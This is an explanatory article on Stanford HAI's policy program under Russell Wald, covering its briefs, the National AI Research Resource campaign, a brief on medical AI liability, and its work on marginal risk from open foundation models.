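# Russell Wald and Stanford HAI's policy briefs, white papers and responses to government

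## How Wald and HAI built the program, and what it publishes

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) opened in March 2019 and has more than 200 fellows and affiliated faculty from Stanford's seven schools. It does interdisciplinary research, gives research grants, runs courses and advises governments on AI. Russell Wald, now its executive director, joined in 2020 as its first Director of Policy. Under him, HAI began publishing short briefs and longer proposals on AI policy, responding when federal agencies ask the public for advice, and training the staff who draft laws.

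The program addresses a mismatch between how academics publish and what policymakers need. Professors write up their findings for other specialists, on a timetable set by peer review. A senator's aide with a hearing in a week needs the same findings in a few pages, with some idea of what a legislator could do about them. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) says the institute began training congressional aides to fill "a perceived gap in exposure to cutting-edge, technical research". In *Empowering Policymakers*, a Stanford HAI article about the training, the institute's policy program manager, Drew Spence, describes "a real thirst in policymaking circles" for academic evidence. Both accounts come from the institute that runs the training, but HAI did receive more than 140 applications from congressional staff for its 2023 course, and took 28 people.

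### From Hoover to HAI

Before joining HAI, Wald led government relations for the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, from 2016 to 2020, according to *Russell Wald*, a biography from George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a visiting fellow. He had earlier run a cybersecurity boot camp for congressional staff and worked as an assistant to the political scientist Amy Zegart. HAI later opened its own boot camp for congressional staff and made Zegart chair of one of its first policy committees.

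Wald was promoted quickly. He was Director of Policy in 2020–21, Managing Director for Policy and Society a year later, Deputy Director by the 2022–23 annual report and Executive Director by the next report. He now oversees research, education, communications and industry programs as well as policy, so other people do most of the daily policy work. A 2022 HAI document credits Daniel Zhang with developing and overseeing the briefs, white papers and responses to government. By 2024 Elena Cryst was director of policy and society. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *Policy* page listed a shared email address and did not name a director, but Cryst, Zhang and Wald had all signed an HAI brief that July.

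HAI credits Wald with establishing the policy program, and that seems fair, but professors led all six policy briefs listed in Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). His current profile, Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald*, mostly lists other kinds of work under his name: proposals for new public institutions, analyses of current policy questions, and formal responses to the White House. He usually shares the byline with several others. Eight people, including HAI's three co-directors, signed the December 2025 response to a White House request about scientific research.

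### What HAI publishes

A policy brief condenses a published academic article into recommendations for regulators and other officials. The professor behind the research normally leads the brief. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, led one that drew on a survey of what people think of Facebook's content moderation and suggested how platforms could improve it. Ram Rajagopal led another that used AI to study which American households install solar panels, so that officials could tailor their incentives. HAI can only produce a brief on a subject that somebody at Stanford has already published on, so topics follow faculty interests at least as much as the congressional calendar. Three of the five briefs from 2021–22 concerned medicine.

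Issue briefs don't have that limit, because they address a current policy question and need not rest on a single article. Policy staff and students often write them. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, written by Wald, Cryst, Zhang and three others and published in December 2024, examines how far universities have fallen behind companies in advanced AI research and recommends ways for government to strengthen universities' role. Universities have a stake in that question, which matters when weighing the advice.

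White papers are longer and contain original research and a proposal from HAI. Wald co-authored two of the best known, a 2021 proposal for a public computing service for researchers and a 2022 proposal for a multilateral institute where like-minded countries would do AI research together and set standards for it.

HAI usually addresses its white papers to policymakers in general, but in 2024 it prepared one for the Congressional Black Caucus, whose members are Black members of Congress. It produced the paper with Black in AI, an organization of Black researchers in the field. Unlike a brief, *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* starts from the caucus's own policy agenda, which its subtitle mentions, and examines what AI would mean for that agenda. HAI had already listed the caucus among its Washington briefings in 2021–22 and 2022–23. According to HAI, the paper was meant to help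 the caucus form a strategy for spreading AI's benefits and managing its risks. HAI's account does not cover what the caucus did with the paper.

Explainers are more modest and summarize a law or a bill for people who have no time to read it. HAI published three in 2021–22, on the European Union's AI Act, the AI provisions of that year's US defense authorization act, and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking. HAI uses its labels loosely and has filed its guide to the European law under both "explainer" and "issue brief".

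HAI's responses to government follow the government's schedule. A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which a government body asks anyone to send evidence or advice before it acts, and a request for comment works the same way. HAI's staff gather scholars who know the subject and file a joint answer. Sixteen people signed the response sent to the Food and Drug Administration in October 2026. A response has an advantage over a brief because the agency has asked the question and is about to make a decision. But companies, trade groups and other universities answer the same notice, often with similar advice, so it is hard to tell later whose letter influenced the decision.

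HAI also published a tracker of the 150 requirements in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so that officials and the public could follow federal bodies' progress. Two other Stanford groups worked on it. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) studies large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) works with agencies to design and test public programs. RegLab's director, the law professor Daniel Ho, had already led a white paper for which his team looked for evidence that more than 200 federal agencies had carried out two earlier executive orders and the AI in Government Act. Work of this type can be useful without proposing new policy, because it shows whether government has kept its existing promises.

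### Committees, workshops and Washington

Besides publishing, Stanford HAI set up three faculty committees in early 2021 to steer its policy work, according to its *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2021). Curt Langlotz of the medical school chaired the committee on healthcare, Zegart the one on international security, and David Engstrom of the law school the one on technology governance. In the following year, the healthcare committee met three times and funded three research grants, including one for a study of legal liability when doctors use AI. The security committee commissioned a study of how the Defense Department could use AI outside combat.

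The healthcare committee was still active in 2026. HAI and Hoover now also sponsor a faculty group on AI and geopolitics, and HAI works with CRFM and RegLab on the governance of foundation models.

Before writing its papers, HAI invites officials, academics, companies and civil society groups to talk candidly in closed workshops, and uses the discussions to decide what to research and recommend. At one workshop in 2023–24, 50 people discussed three uses of AI in healthcare and the regulatory problems each one raises. At another, held in two parts, 32 civil society and technology leaders discussed AI and elections in South Asia, Latin America and Africa.

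The policy team also takes professors to Washington to brief officials. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) lists six federal bodies for 2021–22, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The list for 2022–23 has 16, and HAI counted 18 federal agencies in 2023–24. Contacts in Congress grew from 16 entries on the first list to 24 on the second, then to 42 offices and committees in 2023–24. ChatGPT was released in the middle of this period, and HAI reported an "unprecedented surge" of requests from policymakers. Much of the growth probably reflects that surge rather than the policy team's own efforts.

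The congressional boot camp began in August 2022, when 26 House and Senate staffers spent three days at Stanford. Professors taught sessions on international security, work and healthcare, and the group visited laboratories. HAI chooses staffers from both parties and both chambers, and it focuses on staff because they do much of the work of shaping AI policy. According to HAI's annual reports, Wald created the boot camp. His current profile says he "co-founded" a Congressional Tech Policy Boot Camp, which may mean this event or the older one on cybersecurity.

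HAI has since extended the training beyond Congress. It has taught an online series for government employees with the White House budget office and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and property for federal agencies. The series drew more than 8,000 registrations in one year. In December 2024, HAI held a one-day version of the boot camp for California state officials.

### Output and money

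The table shows what HAI published and how many staffers it trained, based on the four annual reports already named and its report covering 2024–25. Each academic year runs from September to August, so the boot camp falls at the end of it.

| Academic year | Policy briefs | Other policy papers HAI reported | Boot camp staffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 10 | Explainers and white papers, without a total | None |
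| 2021–22 | 5 | 3 explainers, 1 white paper, 4 submissions to federal bodies | 26 |
| 2022–23 | 6 listed, 5 of them new | 2 issue briefs, 1 white paper, 2 responses to requests | 28 |
| 2023–24 | 12 | At least 1 issue brief, 2 white papers, 3 responses to requests | 26 |
| 2024–25 | 9 | 2 issue briefs, 2 white papers, 4 responses to requests | 25 |

These numbers contain minor inconsistencies, which are a reason to check HAI's larger claims against other records. One of the six briefs for 2022–23, on fairness in predicting patients' risks, had already appeared in the previous year's list. HAI elsewhere dates another of the six, on whose opinions language models reflect, to the autumn of 2023, so it may have counted that brief in two years' totals too. HAI also called the 2025 boot camp its "fifth annual" one, although it was the fourth since 2022.

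HAI published about 40 policy briefs in five years, not counting repeats. Output halved in 2021–22, the year of the first boot camp, and peaked in 2023–24.

The program began with little money. In 2019–20 Stanford HAI spent $153,212 on "policy programs and research dissemination", about 1.6 percent of its $9.83 million total. A year later it spent $494,801, about 2.5 percent of $19.83 million. Both figures may understate spending on policy if staff salaries are counted under operations, a separate and much larger entry. From 2021–22 onward the accounts have no policy line, so nobody outside HAI can say what the work costs now.

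HAI says philanthropy pays for the program. In its 2023 report, HAI thanked the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for a gift that helps fund most of its policy and society work, and a year later it also named Bob and Dottie King as donors. Project Liberty, an organization that works on internet reform, pays for summer fellowships that place Stanford graduate students in Washington offices.

Companies fund the institute separately. Amazon Web Services and IBM were early corporate members. In 2022–23, HAI's corporate funders were Accenture, Google, IBM, McKinsey, PepsiCo, SCBx and Wells Fargo, and Google and Microsoft also donated computing time for research. Later members include American Express and PwC. These arrangements mostly support research projects and executive courses, and they are not evidence that a company has altered a policy paper. Still, HAI advises Congress on foundation models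 while taking money from companies that build them.

### What would count as influence

Forty briefs and several dozen meetings a year are evidence that HAI is busy and that officials are willing to meet its people, but not that any official decided differently as a result. For example, a staffer can attend the boot camp and enjoy it but work for a boss who has already made up their mind.

HAI's own people have also worked in the bodies it advises. Fei-Fei Li, one of its co-directors, served on the federal task force that studied a national computing resource for AI research. Ho served on the committee that advises the White House on AI. Rob Reich, a political theorist and HAI senior fellow, took leave in April 2024 to become a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. If a government document repeats an idea from an HAI paper, the idea may have come through someone from HAI rather than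 through the paper.

Evidence of HAI's influence on policy comes in three grades. The weakest is citation, where officials refer to a paper or use its data. In 2022 a Canadian parliamentary committee used figures from the AI Index, HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, in its report on facial recognition. This shows that the figures reached the committee, but not whether its recommendations would have differed without them.

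A government decision that matches a paper's advice is more telling. Researchers at CRFM and elsewhere had argued for legal protection for outsiders who test AI models for flaws, and HAI reports that the US Copyright Office later supported their position in part. But the office had its own lawyers and heard from other people, so it could have reached the same view without the paper. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the advice was unusual, or specific enough that coincidence is unlikely.

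The strongest grade is attribution, where officials say or official records show that the paper led to the decision. HAI's own claims that it "shaped" or "guided" a policy, which are common in its annual reports, do not qualify. An official's thanks can be mere politeness, so the best attributions name the document and specify what it changed. HAI says that Senator Martin Heinrich, a co-chair of the Senate AI Caucus, acknowledged its study's part in advancing the idea of a national research resource. That attribution is second-hand until the senator's own words or the text of the legislation confirm it.

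## The proposal for a national AI research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US program that gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data and AI models they could not afford themselves. It is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research. HAI was promoting the idea by 2019 as the National Research Cloud. Its campaign is a good test of the institute's influence.

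### From an essay to an act of Congress

Stanford HAI has given two dates for the start of the proposal. A timeline in its 2024 annual report puts it in March 2019, the month the institute opened. But Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (October 22, 2019), an essay by co-directors Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, appears to be the first published text to name a National Research Cloud. Wald also gave October 2019 as the starting date in a later interview. The timeline may be off by a year, because HAI published a fuller proposal in March 2020.

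Li and Etchemendy gave the cloud only half a sentence of the essay, in the passage on research. They wanted the federal government to spend at least $120 billion on AI over ten years. Each year, $7 billion would go to public research, $3 billion to education and $2 billion to entrepreneurs.

They then began contacting other universities. By March 28, 2020, when they published Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), the leaders of 22 universities, including Stanford, had agreed to sign a joint letter to Congress and the president. Li and Etchemendy now made a much narrower request, which was easier for Congress to grant than billions of dollars. They asked for a task force of people from academia, government and industry to establish the cloud. To show why academics needed help, they pointed out that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena.

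HAI held the letter back at first because the universities were busy with the pandemic. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the universities did submit it, but the date is unclear.

The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also included the concept in its first recommendations that March. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (Tiedrich and Yoon, 2020) reported that two Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Mikie Sherrill, and a Republican, Anthony Gonzalez, introduced a House bill on June 4, 2020, for a task force to plan a national research cloud. Amazon Web Services, Google and Mozilla backed the bill, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research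 cloud bill in Congress* (2020).

Congress put the measure into its annual defense bill. President Trump vetoed the bill over an unrelated issue, its failure to repeal the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto on New Year's Day 2021, according to The Batch's newsletter article *U.S. New Year's Resolutions for AI*. The definition in the US Code (2020) includes the computing power and government data that HAI proposed, and adds educational tools and user support.

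The case for HAI's influence on this law is fairly strong. The House bill came ten weeks after HAI's announcement and proposed the same first step toward a national research cloud, a task force. But Schmidt's commission was also pressing Congress, and nobody can say whether either campaign would have succeeded alone.

HAI has described its part modestly. Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that HAI "had a role in shaping" the provision, and its *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021) says that Wald "helped shepherd" the proposal into legislation. The disclosures at the front of the white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) are more specific, stating that Wald built a coalition of universities, civil society groups and companies, and lobbied Congress to pass the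 act. The idea came from Li and Etchemendy, who published it before Wald joined HAI, and Wald did much of the political work.

One legislature could create this task force, but the multilateral AI research institute proposed in HAI's 2022 white paper would require several governments to agree on who pays, who hosts it and whose standards apply.

### The 2021 blueprint

The White House announced the task force in June 2021 in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021), and Li was a member. HAI was already preparing advice for it. Earlier that year, Daniel Ho, Wald and Jennifer King, who was HAI's privacy and data policy fellow, had begun teaching a two-quarter practicum at Stanford Law School in which students research a current policy problem. Christopher Wan, a law and business student, was the teaching assistant. In Stanford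 HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Wald imagined handing the practicum's results to the task force and saying, "We just made your job significantly easier".

Thirteen students from law, business and engineering studied existing research clouds and interviewed officials, computer scientists and privacy lawyers. In August 2021 the team gathered comments at a workshop whose participants included congressional staff and people from IBM, OpenAI and Microsoft. The team published the white paper in October.

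Ho and colleagues first claimed that universities were losing the means to do advanced AI research. In 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into academia as into industry. Ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. Training AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, cost an estimated $25 million or more, while Carnegie Mellon's whole Robotics Institute had a budget of $90 million for 2019. There was also a gap between universities. Fortune 500 technology companies and the top 50 universities published five times as many papers per AI conference as universities ranked between 200 and 500.

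Some of the other evidence is weaker. The authors compare $973 million of federal spending on non-defense AI research with $80 billion of research spending by five technology companies, but the second figure covers all the companies' research, not just AI. They also cite an OpenAI list of 15 well-known advances between 2012 and 2018, of which companies made 11, including all eight from 2015 onward. OpenAI drew up that list to show how much computing power mattered, so it probably leaves out academic work that needed little of it.

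Ho and colleagues argued that this matters outside universities because companies favor research that pays off soon, while government-funded academics can work for decades on things with no obvious market. They cited an estimate that 82 percent of the algorithms in use originated in nonprofits and universities with federal support. If academics can't run large experiments, they also can't check what companies say about their own models.

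The white paper's recommendations cover four main questions.

A single agency could easily arrange the computing but would struggle to get data from other agencies. Ho and colleagues therefore suggested that a federally funded research and development center, a research organization with a government sponsor, run the cloud at first. A public-private partnership would take over later, governed jointly by agency officials, academics and technology companies. They advised against making the cloud a separate federal agency because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share personal data with one another.

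The government could supply computing by buying time from commercial cloud companies or by building its own machines. Owning machines is cheaper when researchers keep them busy almost all the time, but buying cloud time is faster, and many researchers already know the commercial software. *Building a National AI Research Resource* recommended subsidizing commercial services immediately, through programs such as NSF's CloudBank, while running a trial of publicly owned machines to see whether they could meet researchers' needs in the long run.

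Professors in any field would qualify for access if their university allows them to lead research projects, and students would work under those professors. Everyone eligible would get a basic allowance without applying for a grant. To keep paperwork down, only people who needed more would have to compete for it.

Under the proposal, researchers would start with government data that is already public and apply, project by project, for anything more sensitive. They would work on restricted data in monitored online "data safe rooms", and the resource would hold no records that identified individuals. Agencies would get computing time as an incentive to contribute data. The plan was to begin with low-risk material such as satellite images. The government used to charge about $600 for each Landsat image, and making the images free in 2008 produced an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year in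 economic benefits.

HAI sent the white paper to the task force and in 2022 commented on its interim findings. By then the issue was whether businesses should have access. Stanford HAI (2022) warned that admitting small businesses and federally funded companies at launch would complicate and delay the project, since the country has 31.7 million small businesses. The official compilation, NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses* (2023), includes HAI's letter and letters from the US Chamber of Commerce, the research organization MITRE and the University of Southern California.

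HAI had an advantage over most of them because Li sat on the body that received the practicum's report, as Ho and colleagues disclosed. She had helped start the campaign and had spoken to the practicum as a guest lecturer.

### What the government built

The task force delivered its final report in January 2023. It recommended a pilot, and President Biden ordered one that year, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 and planned to run it for two years. Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot continued, and his administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a permanent operations center, as NSF noted when it invited bids to run one.

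NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego center. It pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support rather than a new national computer. NSF reported that by September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private partners. Bruch gave a figure of about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states.

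The table compares the white paper's advice with the program as it stood in September 2026.

| Question | Advice from Ho and colleagues | NAIRR in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A federally funded research center, then a partnership with shared governance | NSF, with an operations center led by a university supercomputer center |
| Where computing comes from | Commercial clouds first, plus a trial of publicly owned machines | Companies, federal agencies and universities |
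| Who uses it | Professors who lead projects, and students under them | Researchers, educators and students |
| Which data it offers | Federal agencies' data, with tighter controls on sensitive records | Mainly scientific data, linked through other NSF programs |

The program seems to match the proposal most closely on computing, but the proposal recommended both commercial and public supply, so almost any outcome would have fitted. Its advice on organization was more specific and matches the program less well. NSF calls the program a public-private partnership, but it kept the lead itself and hired two university centers to help run it.

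The program differs most from the plan in its handling of data. Ho and colleagues devoted three of the white paper's nine chapters to opening up government records while protecting privacy. NSF's announcement of the operations center mentions scientific datasets and data infrastructure for research, but does not describe anything like the white paper's system for providing access to sensitive records across agencies. HAI wanted a resource that combined computing with government data, and so far NAIRR has delivered more of the computing than the data.

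### Does a public cloud help the big cloud companies?

The sharpest criticism came in the same month as the white paper, from the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, and Data & Society, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology. On October 1, 2021, they urged the task force to recommend against building the resource at all (AI Now Institute and Data & Society, 2021).

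They argued that recent progress in AI had come from huge amounts of computing and data, which a handful of companies control, along with the software researchers use. No public body could build a substitute soon, so NAIRR would have to rent from the same companies. They expected a program meant to "democratize" AI to increase these companies' control instead, because it would give public money to firms the Biden administration was trying to rein in, make more researchers depend on them, and make them harder to regulate.

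The critics could cite Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. They wanted the money to go instead to scholarships, to fellowships in federal agencies for researchers who study technology's social effects, and to ways for communities harmed by AI to influence its use. They also wanted the project paused until someone had solved the privacy problems of sharing government data.

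HAI was not neutral, since its supporters in 2021 included the big cloud companies and OpenAI, and Ho's RegLab had received computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ho and colleagues listed these ties and said that no donor was involved in the research. That answers the charge that donors wrote the advice, but some of them still stood to gain customers from it.

The authors knew the objection before they published. People from both AI Now and Data & Society had attended their August workshop, and in the white paper's first chapter they acknowledged that the cloud might strengthen large technology companies. They conceded that the cloud would not stop power from concentrating in the industry, and wrote that antitrust needed separate policies. But they had taken the worry into account by proposing the trial of publicly owned machines, and they viewed public ownership more favorably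 than Etchemendy did. They also argued that academics who had their own access to computing could investigate the harms of AI systems, including those that companies sell.

In the HAI interview about the white paper, Ho said he expected industry to be involved, whether by building computing centers, supplying hardware or selling cloud services. So the two sides agreed that companies would get some of the business, but disagreed about whether independent research would hold those companies to account more than the spending would entrench them.

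The critics were right that NAIRR would depend on industry. The pilot's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026), and the last two were on HAI's 2021 list of supporters. Sarah Myers West of AI Now, who had signed the 2021 letter, still argued against the program in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), after the pilot had begun. But a supercomputer center of the kind Etchemendy dismissed now leads the operations center. NSF's announcement gives the number of projects and partners, but not how much of the computing came from companies or what they gained in return. Without that information, the argument about entrenchment is hard to settle.

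### The CREATE AI Act

Congress has not yet established NAIRR in law. The 2021 act created only the task force, and a program that depends on an agency's decisions is easier to cut than one Congress has established. The CREATE AI Act would write the resource into law. The House Science Committee first approved the bill in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law, and its sponsors had to start again in the next Congress.

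Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, led the new House bill. Four senators from both parties, including Martin Heinrich, introduced a Senate version on April 29, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). In June the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another. Obernolte's argument for the bill was close to HAI's from 2020. He feared that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

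Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would establish NAIRR and override many state AI laws. That could give the resource another route into law, but it would tie a popular program to a much more contentious dispute over state laws. As of early December 2026, there was no news of a floor vote on the CREATE AI Act. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

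Wald has continued to argue for the bill in public since becoming executive director. HAI wrote in its 2024 annual report that it "envisioned and championed" the bill. "Championed" is fair, but "envisioned" fits the underlying resource better than the bill, which elected officials sponsored. The bill also differs from HAI's early advice in at least one respect. HAI's own summary of the bill includes start-ups among the users, and HAI had wanted to exclude that kind of access at launch.

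According to HAI, Senator Heinrich acknowledged its part in advancing the idea. In the remarks FedScoop quoted when he reintroduced the bill, Heinrich argued for wider access to AI and did not mention HAI.

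## Three briefs that carried faculty research to policymakers

Most of HAI's policy papers are more modest than its campaign for a national research resource. One deals with injuries from medical AI, another with AI models that anyone can download, and a third with AI that predicts what will happen in physical environments. HAI calls the first a policy brief and the other two issue briefs.

### Who pays when medical AI injures a patient

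In January 2024, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and Neel Guha, a student of law and computer science, published an article in *The New England Journal of Medicine* on who is legally responsible when AI contributes to a patient's injury. On February 8, HAI published a version for policymakers, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024).

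Mello thought fear of lawsuits might keep useful tools out of hospitals. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, she said lawyers seemed to be strongly warning clients about AI in general, which could make hospitals too cautious.

To find out what courts do, Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions, some outside medicine, about physical injuries involving AI or other software. The medical cases fell into three groups. In the first, software for managing care or resources was faulty. For example, a drug-ordering program's confusing screen led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. In the second, doctors relied on software to make a decision about a patient. In the third, software inside a device such as an infusion pump or surgical robot went wrong.

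One case from the second group, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), concerned a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. He died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial because they arguably should have questioned the result. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's license agreement gave doctors the final decision.

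Mello and Guha found that patients often lose in court because they must show how and why the software failed. In most states they must also show that a safer design was available, which is difficult when nobody can see how a model reached its answer. A tool may also work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, so it is hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted it in a particular case. Courts also appeared to treat AI like any other software, so a ruling about a simple program could govern a very different AI tool.

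The authors advised hospitals to judge each tool separately, by asking four questions:

1. How likely is the tool to make errors, and of what kind?
2. How likely is a person or another system to catch an error before it harms someone?
3. How bad would the harm be if nobody caught it?
4. How likely is an injured patient to win compensation?

Hospitals could then use their bargaining power, since many AI developers were competing for their business. A contract could make the developer pay for errors in a model's output and the hospital pay for misusing the model. The contract could also require the developer to carry insurance and explain how it had tested the model.

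This advice is practical, but mostly for hospitals. Mello and Guha address policymakers in one paragraph, suggesting that they require developers to disclose how they train their models and consider guidelines on telling patients when AI is used in their care. The contract terms also do little for patients, because they settle which defendant pays after a patient wins, while patients' main difficulty is winning their cases.

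The journal article was also mainly for hospitals. The authors say it ended with risk-management recommendations for healthcare organizations, which the brief keeps. In shortening the article, they left out how they narrowed 803 cases to 51 and how many of the 51 involved AI rather than ordinary software, which a legislator might want to know. They say that very few did, so the brief is better evidence of how courts treat medical software than of how they will treat AI.

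Mello testified before the Senate Finance Committee the same month. Stanford HAI says the brief "coincided with" her testimony, "enabling immediate congressional engagement on healthcare AI regulation". This is evidence of access to Congress, but not of influence on it. Senators could question Mello in person whether or not they had read the brief, and the journal article was already out. HAI doesn't name any senator who used the brief or any bill that drew on it.

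In November 2024, Mello and Guha were still stressing that regulation urgently needed to adapt, in Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine*. According to Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, Mello has also said that courts are well equipped to settle these questions, though slowly and with inconsistent rulings at first.

### Open models and marginal risk

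The evidence that HAI's work on open foundation models reached government is much clearer. Anyone can download an open foundation model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, then modify the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't see what they do with it or take it back.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open foundation models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Two months later HAI published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which it had developed with CRFM, RegLab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Its ten authors included Daniel Zhang of HAI's policy staff but not Wald.

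The brief drew on a workshop its authors had held that September, according to *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones*, a post announcing the brief. Stanford HAI, however, describes a workshop with 42 people from the federal government, industry and civil society as a follow-up to the brief. The two workshops may be the same event.

Bommasani and colleagues saw three main benefits in open models. They spread power, because a few companies no longer decide alone what a model may be used for. They help innovation, because researchers and small firms can adapt them. Their developers also tend to disclose more, scoring 20 percentage points higher on average than developers of closed models on a 2023 transparency index. CRFM, which helped write the brief, produces that index.

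The authors were less convinced by the evidence of harm. Language models could give dangerous information about pathogens, but so could Wikipedia, and anyone making a weapon would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. Models could write disinformation cheaply, but spreading it was harder. The authors therefore wanted policymakers to ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as search engines. They thought the evidence was too limited to judge this for most kinds of misuse.

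They also warned that rules written for every developer could burden developers of open models the most. If the law held developers liable for whatever people did with their models, developers of open models would be responsible for users they couldn't control. A requirement to watermark AI output would raise a similar problem, since users could modify an open model and remove the watermark.

The brief introduced the question of marginal risk, but the framework for assessing it came two months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also gives this account, though Stanford HAI wrongly says that the brief introduced the framework. The later paper on societal impact had 25 authors, some of whom worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or distribute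 open models and so had an interest in the answer.

The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on sexual images of real people, made by altering pictures without their consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups make the images, and their targets are people they know as well as public figures.
2. **Measure the risk that existed without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
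3. **List the existing defenses.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Efforts to limit the software itself were unlikely to be enough, because it had already spread widely.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can train an open model further to produce images of one particular person, after which even a novice can use it. They can also easily get around its safeguards. Real cases had already caused clear harm.
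5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Cracking down on models tailored for this purpose, and on the images themselves, is more realistic.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing models that are already public, however safe future ones are, and some will move to encrypted or anonymous services.

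The authors concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They did not find considerable added risk from software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. But that conclusion was about the models of early 2024, and it assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so the risk needs to be reassessed.

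Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They judged that its treatment of cyberattacks lacked both a baseline for existing risk and evidence of added risk. They noted that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong.

### Did NTIA adopt the framework?

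In March 2024, Bommasani and others from the Stanford and Princeton group answered NTIA's request for comment, urging it to consider marginal risk. NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), on July 30.

Stanford HAI says that policymakers, including NTIA, have "widely adopted" the framework. NTIA's report supports part of that claim. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, which it defined, much as the brief had, as the risk that open weights add compared with closed models or other technologies. In an endnote, it quoted 17 comments in favor of this approach, including one from Bommasani and colleagues, and cited Kapoor and colleagues for their framework. It cited the brief itself in a different note, about openness being a matter of degree.

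NTIA did not use the six steps, though. It wrote its own test, under which a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the report to cover.
- It comes from future models, over and above the open models already available.

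The first two conditions closely resemble the question in the HAI brief, and the third is new. NTIA also applied the test to benefits, whereas Kapoor and colleagues offered no way to weigh benefits against risks.

NTIA adopted the concept, but not the whole framework. "Widely" is also generous, because NTIA is the only policymaker HAI names in that passage. Still, this is much better evidence than the Senate hearing, since NTIA put the idea at the center of its report's analysis and cited the people who had promoted it. It is still unclear how much difference they made. Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce all asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk. Some of them may have picked up the idea from the Stanford and Princeton group, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security did when it cited Kapoor in its own comment. But NTIA would have heard the argument from companies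 with a stake in open models anyway.

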